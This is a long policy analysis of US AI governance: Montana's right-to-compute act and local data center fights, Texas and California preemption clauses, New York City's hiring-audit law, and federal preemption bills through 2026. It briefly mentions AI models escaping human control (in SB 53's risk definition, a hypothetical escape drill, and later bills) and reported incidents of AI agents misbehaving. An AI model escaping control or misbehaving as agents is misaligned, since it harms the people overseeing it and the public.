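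Governments can win under strict scrutiny. Voters in Louisiana in 2012 and Missouri in 2014 amended their state constitutions to require it for gun restrictions. Louisiana's supreme court still upheld a ban on gun possession by people with felony convictions in 2014, and it also upheld limits on juveniles carrying handguns. Missouri's supreme court upheld that state's felon ban in 2016. Courts could also uphold a computing rule backed by strong evidence. But the gun laws were old, most states had similar ones, and no one doubted that guns could kill. A county that passed the country's first ordinance on a new AI system would have none of those advantages, so the gun cases are a better guide to how courts would treat rules on fraud or noise than rules on new risks.

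### Who has to obey the test

SB 212 covers "the state" and every branch of it, but a legislature cannot bind its successors by ordinary statute. If a later legislature passes an AI law that conflicts with the act, courts will normally apply the newer and more specific law. Legislators can also exempt a subject from the act's test or declare that a new law satisfies it. City councils have none of these options, and the act binds local officials and agency staff most firmly. Ohio's bill makes this arrangement explicit.

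In the act's findings, the legislature stated that the Montana constitution's protections for property and expression already "embody the notion" of a right to use computing tools. Courts don't have to accept that reading, but one could find it persuasive. If it did, the right would apply to the legislature's own laws, and repealing SB 212 would not remove it.

The division of power mattered more in Montana than it would in most states because the legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years. Cities, counties and agencies had to follow the test, and only the legislature could easily have set it aside. But from the spring of 2025 until January 2027, the legislature was out of session unless someone called it back for a special one.

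New Hampshire considered a constitutional amendment, which would have bound everyone. The New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6 (2025) Detail* (2025) gives its text. Under the first sentence, the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed." The second prohibited "discriminatory rates, restrictions, or limitations that unreasonably burden this right", which is a milder test than Montana's because it allows reasonable burdens. But the reference to rates might have applied to electricity prices, at a time when states are debating whether data centers should pay more for power. If the amendment had passed, undoing it would have required another amendment, approved by two-thirds of those voting on it.

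A House committee voted 17 to 0 against the proposal in November 2025, and the full House rejected it by voice vote on January 7, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute*. In March 2026 the House did pass HB 1124, a bill to put Montana's compelling-interest test in statute. After a Senate hearing in April and a vote in May, the bill went to interim study, which sets a bill aside for further work, and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *Protect right to own and use computing resources* (2026).

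### The case for a right to compute, and the case against

Supporters think that ordinary review gives computer users too little protection. Courts uphold most economic rules without looking closely at the evidence, so a legislature or a city can impose an expensive requirement based on a vague fear. MultiState was tracking 986 state bills on AI during the 2025 sessions, and a small company could not have fought more than a few of them. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in its written testimony, *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute*, that the right makes legislators weigh the cost of compliance and gives innovators a way to seek redress. The first claim does not fit the version of the bill that the committee reported, which exempts the legislature.

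The foundation also wanted the Ohio bill to be stricter. It objected to treating AI-generated content as grounds for a compelling interest, because agencies and cities could use it to justify new burdens.

A deeper argument for these laws is that rights must be in place before the public turns against the people who need them. Free speech would mean little if a city could suspend it whenever a speaker became unpopular, and computing may now be in a similar position. Tanner Avery of the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank that backed SB 212, told the Mountain States Policy Center that the act protects expression and property "regardless of whether they are exercised with traditional means or modern computational tools". Someone who writes a program criticizing the government deserves the same protection as someone who prints a pamphlet.

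But constitutional speech and property rights already protect that programmer. SB 212 mostly adds protection for activities that would not otherwise get strict scrutiny, such as a company's choice of where to put its servers or whether to let software answer emergency calls. The comparison with free speech is weaker for these activities because the harm they cause may be physical and is often unknown at first. The constitutional right to free speech also limits the legislature itself, whereas the legislature can repeal a right it created by statute.

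Prabhakar (2025), in *A smart AI rule to run in the AI race*, argues that Ohio's bill would give investors regulatory certainty. The bill would discourage some local rules, but its broad test and undefined terms also create uncertainty, because neither a company nor a city can know whether an ordinance is valid until a judge rules on it. A state rule with a fixed noise limit and a fixed distance from homes would give investors much more certainty.

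### Data centers and local power in Montana

So far the act has mattered most in disputes over data centers. In August 2025 Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data center near Broadview, in Yellowstone County. Residents worried about water and electricity prices asked the county to stop it. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) reported that local officials blamed the act for their inability to respond. "We don't know what we have the power to do," said Mark Morse, the county commission chair. His remark suggests that the act discouraged local rules before any court had applied it.

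Other laws did more than SB 212 to stop the residents' own effort. They had circulated an initiative to require approval from two-thirds of the county's registered voters before anyone could build or expand a data center. The county's lawyers thought it probably violated the state constitution. They relied on *Treasure County v. Edlund*, in which the Montana Supreme Court ruled that a citizens' initiative on wind farms went beyond counties' zoning powers (Drew, 2026, *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation*). The initiative then failed because it missed the deadline for submitting signatures, which a 2025 election law had moved from August to July. The county did not tell the organizers about the change until the new date had passed, and had learned of it from a lawyer for Quantica (Drew, 2026, *Citizens group gets temporary reprieve in Butte-Silver Bow data center lawsuit*).

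The organizers tried again with an initiative requiring the county to disclose its communications with the data center industry, and in October the county sued over that one too (Tollefson, 2026, *Yellowstone County sues over initiative aimed at Quantica data center*). In Butte-Silver Bow, where a similar petition ran into the same deadline, a judge temporarily ordered officials not to reject the signatures. Commissioners there voted in September to pursue a moratorium of their own (Thompson, 2026, *Butte-Silver Bow County commission votes to pursue temporary moratorium on data centers*).

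Missoula County acted more directly when its commissioners voted unanimously on July 9, 2026, to stop new and expanding data centers for a year. Montana Public Radio's *Missoula County approves one-year pause in data center development* (2026) called it the first such policy by any Montana county. The county had adopted data center rules in 2021, after a cryptocurrency mine at a former lumber mill in Bonner caused noise and heavy electricity use. Those rules kept data centers in industrial zones and required them to bring new renewable energy onto the grid. In March 2026, the company Krambu applied to build a data center at the same mill that would use up to 29 megawatts. From the application, planners saw how much the old rules left out, including water use and backup generator exhaust. The mill's owner withdrew his support for the project in the week of the vote.

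The moratorium is based on a state law that allows interim zoning in an emergency. According to Fairbanks in *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers*, the county must start a study within 30 days to verify that the emergency exists, and it may extend the pause only once, for another year. A county attorney told residents that the county could not ban data centers permanently. This procedure comes close to what Collingridge meant by a corrigible decision, because a county can act on a reasonable suspicion, investigate, and then either write permanent rules or let the restriction end.

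SB 212 requires a government to prove the need for a restriction before imposing it. If a company had challenged the moratorium, the county could have relied on the act's nuisance example for noise, heat and fumes. But the planning director, Karen Hughes, said energy and water consumption were the crux of the emergency. Heavy use of a shared power grid or aquifer is harder to call a common-law nuisance than a loud fan is, so the act's list gave the least support to the county's main concern. After Krambu withdrew, no project was pending, so no company had an immediate reason to sue. In November the commissioners accepted the study and told staff to draft new zoning rules (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations*).

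The first widely noticed lawsuit under the act is against the city of Missoula, whose zoning is separate from the county's. The city allows data centers only in heavy industrial districts, and its zoning map has no such districts. Its old rules did not count a business as a data center if computers filled less than half of its building. In October 2026 the council closed what staff called a "loophole" by broadening the definition, according to Weiss (2026) in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*.

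CubCloud AI, a local company, sued the city on November 4. Its computers take up about 20 percent of its building, so it had complied with the old rules, according to *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (MATR, 2026), a summary on a Montana business site. The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona group that litigates for limited government, represents the company. CubCloud argues that the new rules keep it from expanding, serve no compelling interest, and are not narrowly tailored (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The city attorney has said that the city will defend the rules.

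CubCloud is a strong plaintiff for supporters of the act because it is a small business, with about one room of servers, restricted by a rule written with enormous facilities in mind. The city could have set limits on noise, light or pollution instead. Missoula can defend its definition of a data center because a small room of modern AI servers can draw more power than a large room of older ones, so floor area is a poor guide to a data center's impact. But that argument supports limiting electricity use better than it supports keeping every data center out of the city. If the court applies SB 212 as the company reads it, Missoula will probably have to narrow its ordinance.

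No court had ruled by early December. The legislature returns in early 2027 and may change the law before a higher court interprets it. An ordinary majority could strengthen the act or exempt zoning from it. Josh Slotnick, a Missoula County commissioner, expects AI companies to lobby the legislature. He told residents at the July hearing that they would have to make their case again in Helena, since the legislature has "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done."

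## Local preemption inside state AI laws: Texas and California compared

Montana's right-to-compute law lets a city restrict AI if it can prove the need. In 2025, Texas and California each passed an AI law with a clause that voids certain local rules regardless of the city's evidence. The Texas clause covers nearly every local rule on the use of AI, while California's covers only one subject, which the state regulates itself.

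### The two clauses

HB 149, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, "supersedes and preempts" any local ordinance, resolution, rule or other regulation "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems." It defines these as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, including predictions and recommendations. The definition covers chatbots, facial recognition cameras, and software that ranks job applicants. The preemption clause has no sunset, and because it sets no starting date for the local rules it covers, it applies to old ordinances as well as new ones. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 0, the House accepted the Senate's changes 121 to 17, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026.

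Texas cities had already lost much of this authority. The Texas Regulatory Consistency Act of 2023 bars them from regulating in any field that certain state codes occupy, unless a statute allows it. One of those codes is the Business & Commerce Code, which now contains HB 149.

California's SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, is much narrower. Its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), voids a local law only if that law specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model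 helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

The clause applies to local laws adopted on or after January 1, 2025, six days before the bill was introduced, so no city could have kept a rule by passing it while legislators debated the bill.

*SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists local preemption among the changes that narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Several business and technology groups still opposed the bill or wanted more changes, and the analysis does not identify who asked for the preemption clause. Anti-smoking campaigners faced a similar trade in the 1990s, when modest state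 restrictions came with a ban on stricter local ones. California gave up less local regulation, since no city there appears to have been regulating frontier developers.

### What the states require instead

HB 149 mostly forbids people to misuse AI on purpose. Nobody may develop or deploy a system:

- in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime
- with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group
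- with the sole intent of violating someone's constitutional rights
- with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes

Nor may anyone intentionally distribute a chatbot that describes sexual conduct while imitating a child.

Few companies set out to do these things. AI more often causes harm by working badly or having unintended effects, and the act does not require private companies to test their systems, report accidents or keep records. Outside health care, private businesses do not have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, though government agencies do. Cities must also obey the act when they use AI. They may not use it for social scoring, which means rating people on their behavior or traits in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, or to identify people from biometric data without consent if gathering the data would violate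 their rights.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rules in court. The office must first give a violator 60 days to fix the problem, and it cannot sue if the violator does so and documents the fix. Fines run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. The attorney general can demand a company's performance measures and its list of known limitations, but only after receiving a complaint through an online form. The office had until September 1, 2026, eight months after the law took effect, to put the form online.

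A seven-member state council can study AI and recommend laws but cannot issue binding rules. Texas's 2017 driverless car law left the same gap. The legislature can add requirements, but its next regular session does not begin until January 2027.

SB 53 imposes its own duties on the subject it bars cities from regulating. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects safety employees who report dangers.

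These duties are also limited. The committee analysis called the bill "very light-touch" because it leaves each company to write its own safety standards. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, a small sum for a company of that size. But the state will at least receive information, and its Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions. SB 53 also preserves other legal duties and remedies, so injured people can still sue under existing law.

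California's clause is therefore ceiling preemption on one subject. The Texas clause is ceiling preemption for a few kinds of intentional misuse and vacuum preemption for most other uses of AI.

### Five ordinances under both laws

Five hypothetical ordinances show how differently the clauses work. In the table, "survives" means only that the AI law itself does not void the ordinance, though other state laws might.

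| Imagined ordinance | Texas, HB 149 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on facial recognition in shops | Void | Survives |
| Yearly bias audits of hiring software | Void | Survives, but discrimination law may block it |
| Limit on rent-setting software | Void if the software counts as AI | Survives |
| Safeguards for chatbots that children use | Void | Survives |
| Safety rule for a frontier developer | Void for use, unclear for training | Void |

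An older Texas law requires a business to inform people and get their consent before it captures their face geometry for a commercial purpose. HB 149 exempts AI systems that prevent or detect illegal activity from that requirement. A store that scans every face to look for known shoplifters therefore seems to need no consent, and its city cannot impose a stricter rule. It is less clear whether a city may forbid its own police to use facial recognition. Read literally, HB 149's preemption clause covers any local "resolution" or "rule" on using AI, but a city could argue that instructions to its own staff are not regulation.

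An audit of hiring software compares how often it selects people from different groups. Under HB 149, a gap between groups, known as disparate impact, does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. Texas bars cities from requiring such audits and gives the results little weight when employers conduct them voluntarily. In California, the obstacle to a local audit requirement would be the state's employment-discrimination statute, which reserves that field for the state, with limited exceptions. A city would have to argue that the requirement is a disclosure rule and does not regulate discrimination.

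Rent-setting software that advises many landlords at once may help them raise prices together. A program that learns from market data fits the Texas definition of AI, but a fixed formula in a spreadsheet may not. A Texas city might do better to ban landlords from pooling confidential rent data by any means, without mentioning software, though the 2023 act could block that too. HB 149 has no rule on rents, which would leave the problem to state and federal antitrust law. San Francisco banned rent-setting software in 2024, and SB 53 does not affect that ordinance.

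Texas law would void a city ordinance requiring chatbot companies to check users' ages and alert a parent when a child talks about suicide. The state's own ban on AI that encourages self-harm would not cover a company whose chatbot did this to a child unless someone had intended it to. In California, the ordinance would survive SB 53 even if the chatbot came from a frontier developer, because harm to one child at a time is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A separate 2025 California statute regulates companion chatbots, and a court would have to decide whether it leaves cities room to add their own rules.

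**Frontier safety.** Now suppose a city requires any frontier developer with a laboratory there to rehearse, once a year with the fire department, what to do if a model escapes its control. SB 53 voids that rule because it is about exactly the subject the state reserved. Small changes in the wording might save it:

- A drill for every company that handles dangerous pathogens would not be specifically about frontier developers.
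- A duty to report accidents that injure ten people would concern harm below the law's threshold of 50.
- A refusal to buy software from developers without outside audits might count as purchasing and not regulation.
- A rule for companies whose models all fall below 10^26 operations would not concern frontier developers at all. SB 53's own findings acknowledge that such companies' models may someday pose catastrophic risks.

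Texas has no state rule on catastrophic risk, so if it removed local power here, neither state nor local rules would cover that risk. It is unclear how much the word "use" covers. Elsewhere the act regulates people who "develop or deploy" AI, which suggests that the legislature distinguished developing AI from using it. A city could argue that a rule on training a model, or on guarding it against theft, is not about its use. Even if that argument succeeded, the 2023 act might still preempt the city's rule.

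### What Portland and New York City have learned

Two of the imagined ordinances resemble real ones. In 2020 Portland, Oregon, became the first American city to restrict private companies' use of facial recognition. Its law covers places open to the public, with exceptions for purposes such as legal compliance and unlocking a personal device (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). People can sue a business that breaks it.

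Portland's law shows that a city can write and keep such a rule, but it provides little evidence of how well the rule works. No one appears to have published a study of compliance. Shoppers cannot tell by looking at a camera whether software is matching their faces, so a lack of lawsuits could mean that businesses obey or that nobody has noticed violations. If the law had required businesses to register face-matching systems, Portland could offer other cities better evidence.

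New York City's Local Law 144 has produced much more. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify the people it screens. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group:

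impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.70. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but not to act on it.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers' websites, where they found 18 audit reports (about 5 percent) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3 percent). These low rates do not prove that most employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. An employer without a posted audit may be violating the law, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may not use such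 a tool. The researchers called this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which may mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse numbers kept them private.

In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, who described how this happened. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their products exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and tool vendors.

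The city did little to find violations. The New York State Comptroller's office audited its enforcement in 2025 and found that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. When the auditors called the city's 311 line to ask about hiring tools, about three-quarters of their calls did not reach the right office.

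Opponents of local AI rules can fairly cite this record. New York has more money and staff than any other American city but still enforced its law poorly, so a small town would probably do worse. The results also don't show that the audits made hiring fairer.

Research on New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a legislature that wants audits should not let employers decide whether they are covered or rely on complaints from applicants who never learn that software rejected them. Researchers could find these flaws because the city had a law to study. A similar ordinance would be void in Texas, so no city there can try a better version. Preemption would also have spared Texas employers the cost of a law with no proven benefit, which is an advantage if the improved versions fail too.

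### New York State's law has no local clause

New York State's RAISE Act regulates the same companies as SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office can write additional rules.

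The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) does not appear to limit local rules. None of its ten listed sections is about local preemption, and one makes the act's duties cumulative with those under other laws. New York City could therefore try to pass its own safety rule for frontier developers. A developer could respond that the state has implicitly taken over the subject, and the state office's broad rulemaking power would support that argument.

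New York passed a frontier AI safety law without preempting local rules, which suggests that states do not need preemption to pass such laws. It may still be too early to judge, because no city has yet passed its own rules, and legislators could add a preemption clause if one did.

### Counting the bills

The Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes what it calls abusive preemption, began tracking AI bills in 2026. Its *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) counted 12 bills in nine states as of late April. Five were right-to-compute bills. Three, in Georgia and Florida, would have kept local governments from dealing with AI systems that foreign entities own or control. The center described two more, in Illinois and New Hampshire, as bans on all local AI regulation.

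Four of the 12 had already failed, including the New Hampshire ban and both Florida bills. The center listed an Arizona bill and New Hampshire's HB 1124 as moving, though HB 1124 later stalled. These numbers are small compared with the nearly 850 preemption bills on all subjects that the center counted in its *2026 Mid-Session Trends in State Preemption* (2026). This was the center's first year of tracking AI bills, so the count cannot show a trend.

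The survey misdescribed the Illinois bill, HB 5221. The Illinois General Assembly's *Consumer Data Privacy Act* (2026) is a privacy bill that gives consumers rights over their personal data. The home-rule clause that the center quoted would stop cities from regulating how companies process personal data. That would block many, but not all, local AI rules, because hiring software and facial recognition both depend on personal data. The bill had also stalled before the survey came out. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5221* (2026) shows that it went back to the House Rules Committee on March 27, and LegiScan's *IL HB5221* (2026) lists it as dead.

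Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* repeated the center's description of the Illinois bill. It also quoted Leslie Zellers, one of the center's legal leads, who attributed the bills to technology companies and other corporate interests that want to sell AI without limits. That may be true of some bills, but the enacted clauses have a more mixed history. Anthropic and a coalition of AI safety, labor and civil society groups supported SB 53, a safety law that also preempts local rules.

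Illinois has since done the same. Governor JB Pritzker signed another bill, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State" and bars home-rule cities from regulating them. The clause needed only an ordinary majority because the state will regulate the subject itself. An amendment to a third bill, on telling consumers when they are talking to a chatbot, would also preempt home rule on that subject, according to *The County Lens*, from the state's association of counties (ISACo).

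SB 315 places stricter requirements on AI developers than SB 53 does in exchange for limiting local power. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the findings, a requirement that California legislators had dropped. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, while California reserves only the management of catastrophic risk. If Chicago set safeguards for children's chatbots, a company whose chatbot ran on a frontier model could argue that the city was regulating the model. The city would answer that it was regulating a product, and the Illinois act does not settle the question.

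The timing is another weakness. The duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin in January 2028, but the home-rule clause has no such delay, so Chicago may lose its power over frontier models well before the state's main protections begin.

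## Federal proposals to override state and local AI laws

In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress proposed overriding state AI laws, much as Texas had overridden its cities' rules. The main proposals would bind both states and their "political subdivisions", the statutory term for cities, counties and other local governments. A Wisconsin town kept its pesticide ordinance in 1991 because federal law, unlike these proposals, did not mention local rules.

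States have somewhat more protection from Congress than cities have from their states. Congress can override state law only when it uses a power the Constitution gives it, but its power over interstate commerce easily covers AI software. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that to override state law, Congress must regulate private conduct and cannot simply order a state not to legislate. A federal ban on state AI rules with no accompanying federal rule might violate this requirement, although courts might uphold it by reading it as giving companies a right to operate free of state rules.

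### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a moratorium on state and local AI regulation in that year's budget bill. It would have barred states and their political subdivisions from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce for ten years. The clause exempted generally applicable laws, such as those on fraud, and laws that made AI easier to deploy. It would have suspended existing AI laws and blocked new ones without setting a federal standard in their place, making it a nationwide form of vacuum preemption. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

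The Senate could pass a budget bill by simple majority only if its provisions mainly concerned federal money. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of new broadband grants. In the last days before the vote, he and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to cut it to five years and exempt some laws protecting children and artists, but Blackburn soon withdrew from the deal. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since Cruz voted for removal once it was clear he had lost.

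State officials of both parties had opposed the moratorium. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress in May that the moratorium would eliminate protections against known harms without replacing them. In June, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked the Senate to remove it.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump revived the idea in November 2025, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In December he signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also called for draft legislation to override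 state law, with exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI.

A president cannot void a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade a judge that a particular law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress has passed few AI statutes that state laws could conflict with. A federal agency that tries to preempt state law on its own needs authority from Congress. The Federal Communications Commission lost in court because it lacked clear authority when it tried to help Chattanooga and Wilson expand their networks. The order could still discourage a state from regulating AI if the state did not want to risk a lawsuit or lose a grant.

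In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to enact a framework that would have preempted state laws on AI developers' liability and shielded developers from lawsuits without creating a new agency to write rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Jung, of the technology policy group TechFreedom, argued that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

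### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

That compromise came on June 4, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override fewer laws than the moratorium, for three years instead of ten, and replace them with federal rules.

The override applied to state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It left alone generally applicable laws, lawsuits under common law, and laws on how people use or deploy AI. The replacement, set out in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, resembled California's SB 53 with stronger enforcement:

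- Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations.
- They would report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on the same deadlines as in SB 53.
- They would hire an auditor licensed by CAISI to check their compliance and judge whether their framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.
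- State attorneys general could receive the incident and audit reports and go to court to stop violations.

The override would expire after three years, but the federal duties would continue. As written, the draft would therefore have kept state and local governments from setting stricter rules on model development for those three years, and let them do so afterward.

The main dispute was how many laws the bill would have voided. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a document from Trahan's office named California's law on disclosing training data, part of its law on watermarking, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The document called the safety laws "federalized", a distinction the bill did not make.

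In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) expected courts to apply the draft more broadly. The draft defined development as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. Under clauses like this one, courts tend to judge a state law by its effect. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, a state law regulating companies that offer chatbots to children might be struck down if the companies could comply only by retraining the model.

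Bullock therefore thought the draft would almost certainly void parts of Texas's HB 149, including its ban on developing AI with the intent of producing child sexual abuse material. He was more worried about laws that states had not yet written. Congress passes AI laws so rarely, he argued, that the country might lock in "a good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework indefinitely." Other commentators read the clause as covering only the three states' frontier safety laws, and Bullock said he and most safety advocates could accept or support the bill if an amendment made that clear.

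The draft would also have barred both Texas and its cities from regulating the development of a model. Its exception for "use" would have preserved only the legislature's power, because HB 149 already voids Texas cities' rules on using AI. The legislature meets in regular session every other year.

### Narrower bills, then floors

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It replaced the word "development" with a list of subjects on which states and cities could not impose new duties on AI developers: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) says the clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies." The clause spares laws protecting minors and rules for people who deploy or use AI. This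 is close to the one-to-one exchange Bullock had asked for.

The new bill was also stronger in that it let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one, renewable only with fresh evidence. But the office's summary gives no end date for the override. If the bill had none, states would have lost authority over a smaller area, but indefinitely.

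*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senate negotiators were drafting their own bill, which would override state AI laws, according to a September 11 Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. They had not published the bill's text, so it was unclear how many state laws it would override.

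On October 16 Politico published a bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the bill would preempt much the same state frontier laws as the FRONTIER Act and would likewise leave child safety laws in place. It would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The federal government could suspend one only by persuading a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or outside evaluators. The evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or define what counted as a safe model.

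Hashim, a critic of the bill, says its provisions on companies' security and on AI systems that escape containment or automate AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's. Combining an override with fixed federal rules is still hard to defend on Collingridge's terms, because only Congress could correct a mistake. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

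Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced his MONITOR Act on December 3. A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws. In about eighteen months, the leading proposals had moved from blocking state laws without a federal standard, to setting a federal standard that states could not exceed, to setting a federal minimum that states could exceed.

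| Proposal | State and local laws it would override | How long | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI | Ten years | Nothing |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development | Three years | Published safety frameworks, licensed auditors, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date in the summary | Similar duties, plus emergency orders |
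| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with the extent unpublished | Unpublished | Duty of care and power to block models |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Frontier AI laws, and state orders suspending models | Not reported | Self-certified evaluators; blocking by court order |
| Revised FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE, late 2026 | No stronger state laws | Does not apply | A new Commerce Department regulator with power to block models |

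None of these has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford call the change "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable", and Hashim attributes it partly to a summer of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. But dropping the override reduced formal Republican support. Obernolte, who had long sought federal preemption, is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, and Maloy is the only Republican on any of the three bills. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January will have to start again in a Congress controlled by Democrats. The president, a Republican who wants one federal standard, can still veto a bill without one.

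### The case for one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the most advanced systems "are built in one state and used in all 50". A company trains a model once and releases the same one everywhere, so it cannot easily build separate versions for Illinois and Ohio. Protections that depend on where a person lives also leave out most of the country, and the risks of a frontier model cross state lines.

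Another argument is that if a developer must satisfy every state with one model, the strictest large state effectively sets the rule for all of them, even though people in the other 49 states can't vote for its legislators. Californians have this kind of influence over a company in Texas, and the reverse could also happen.

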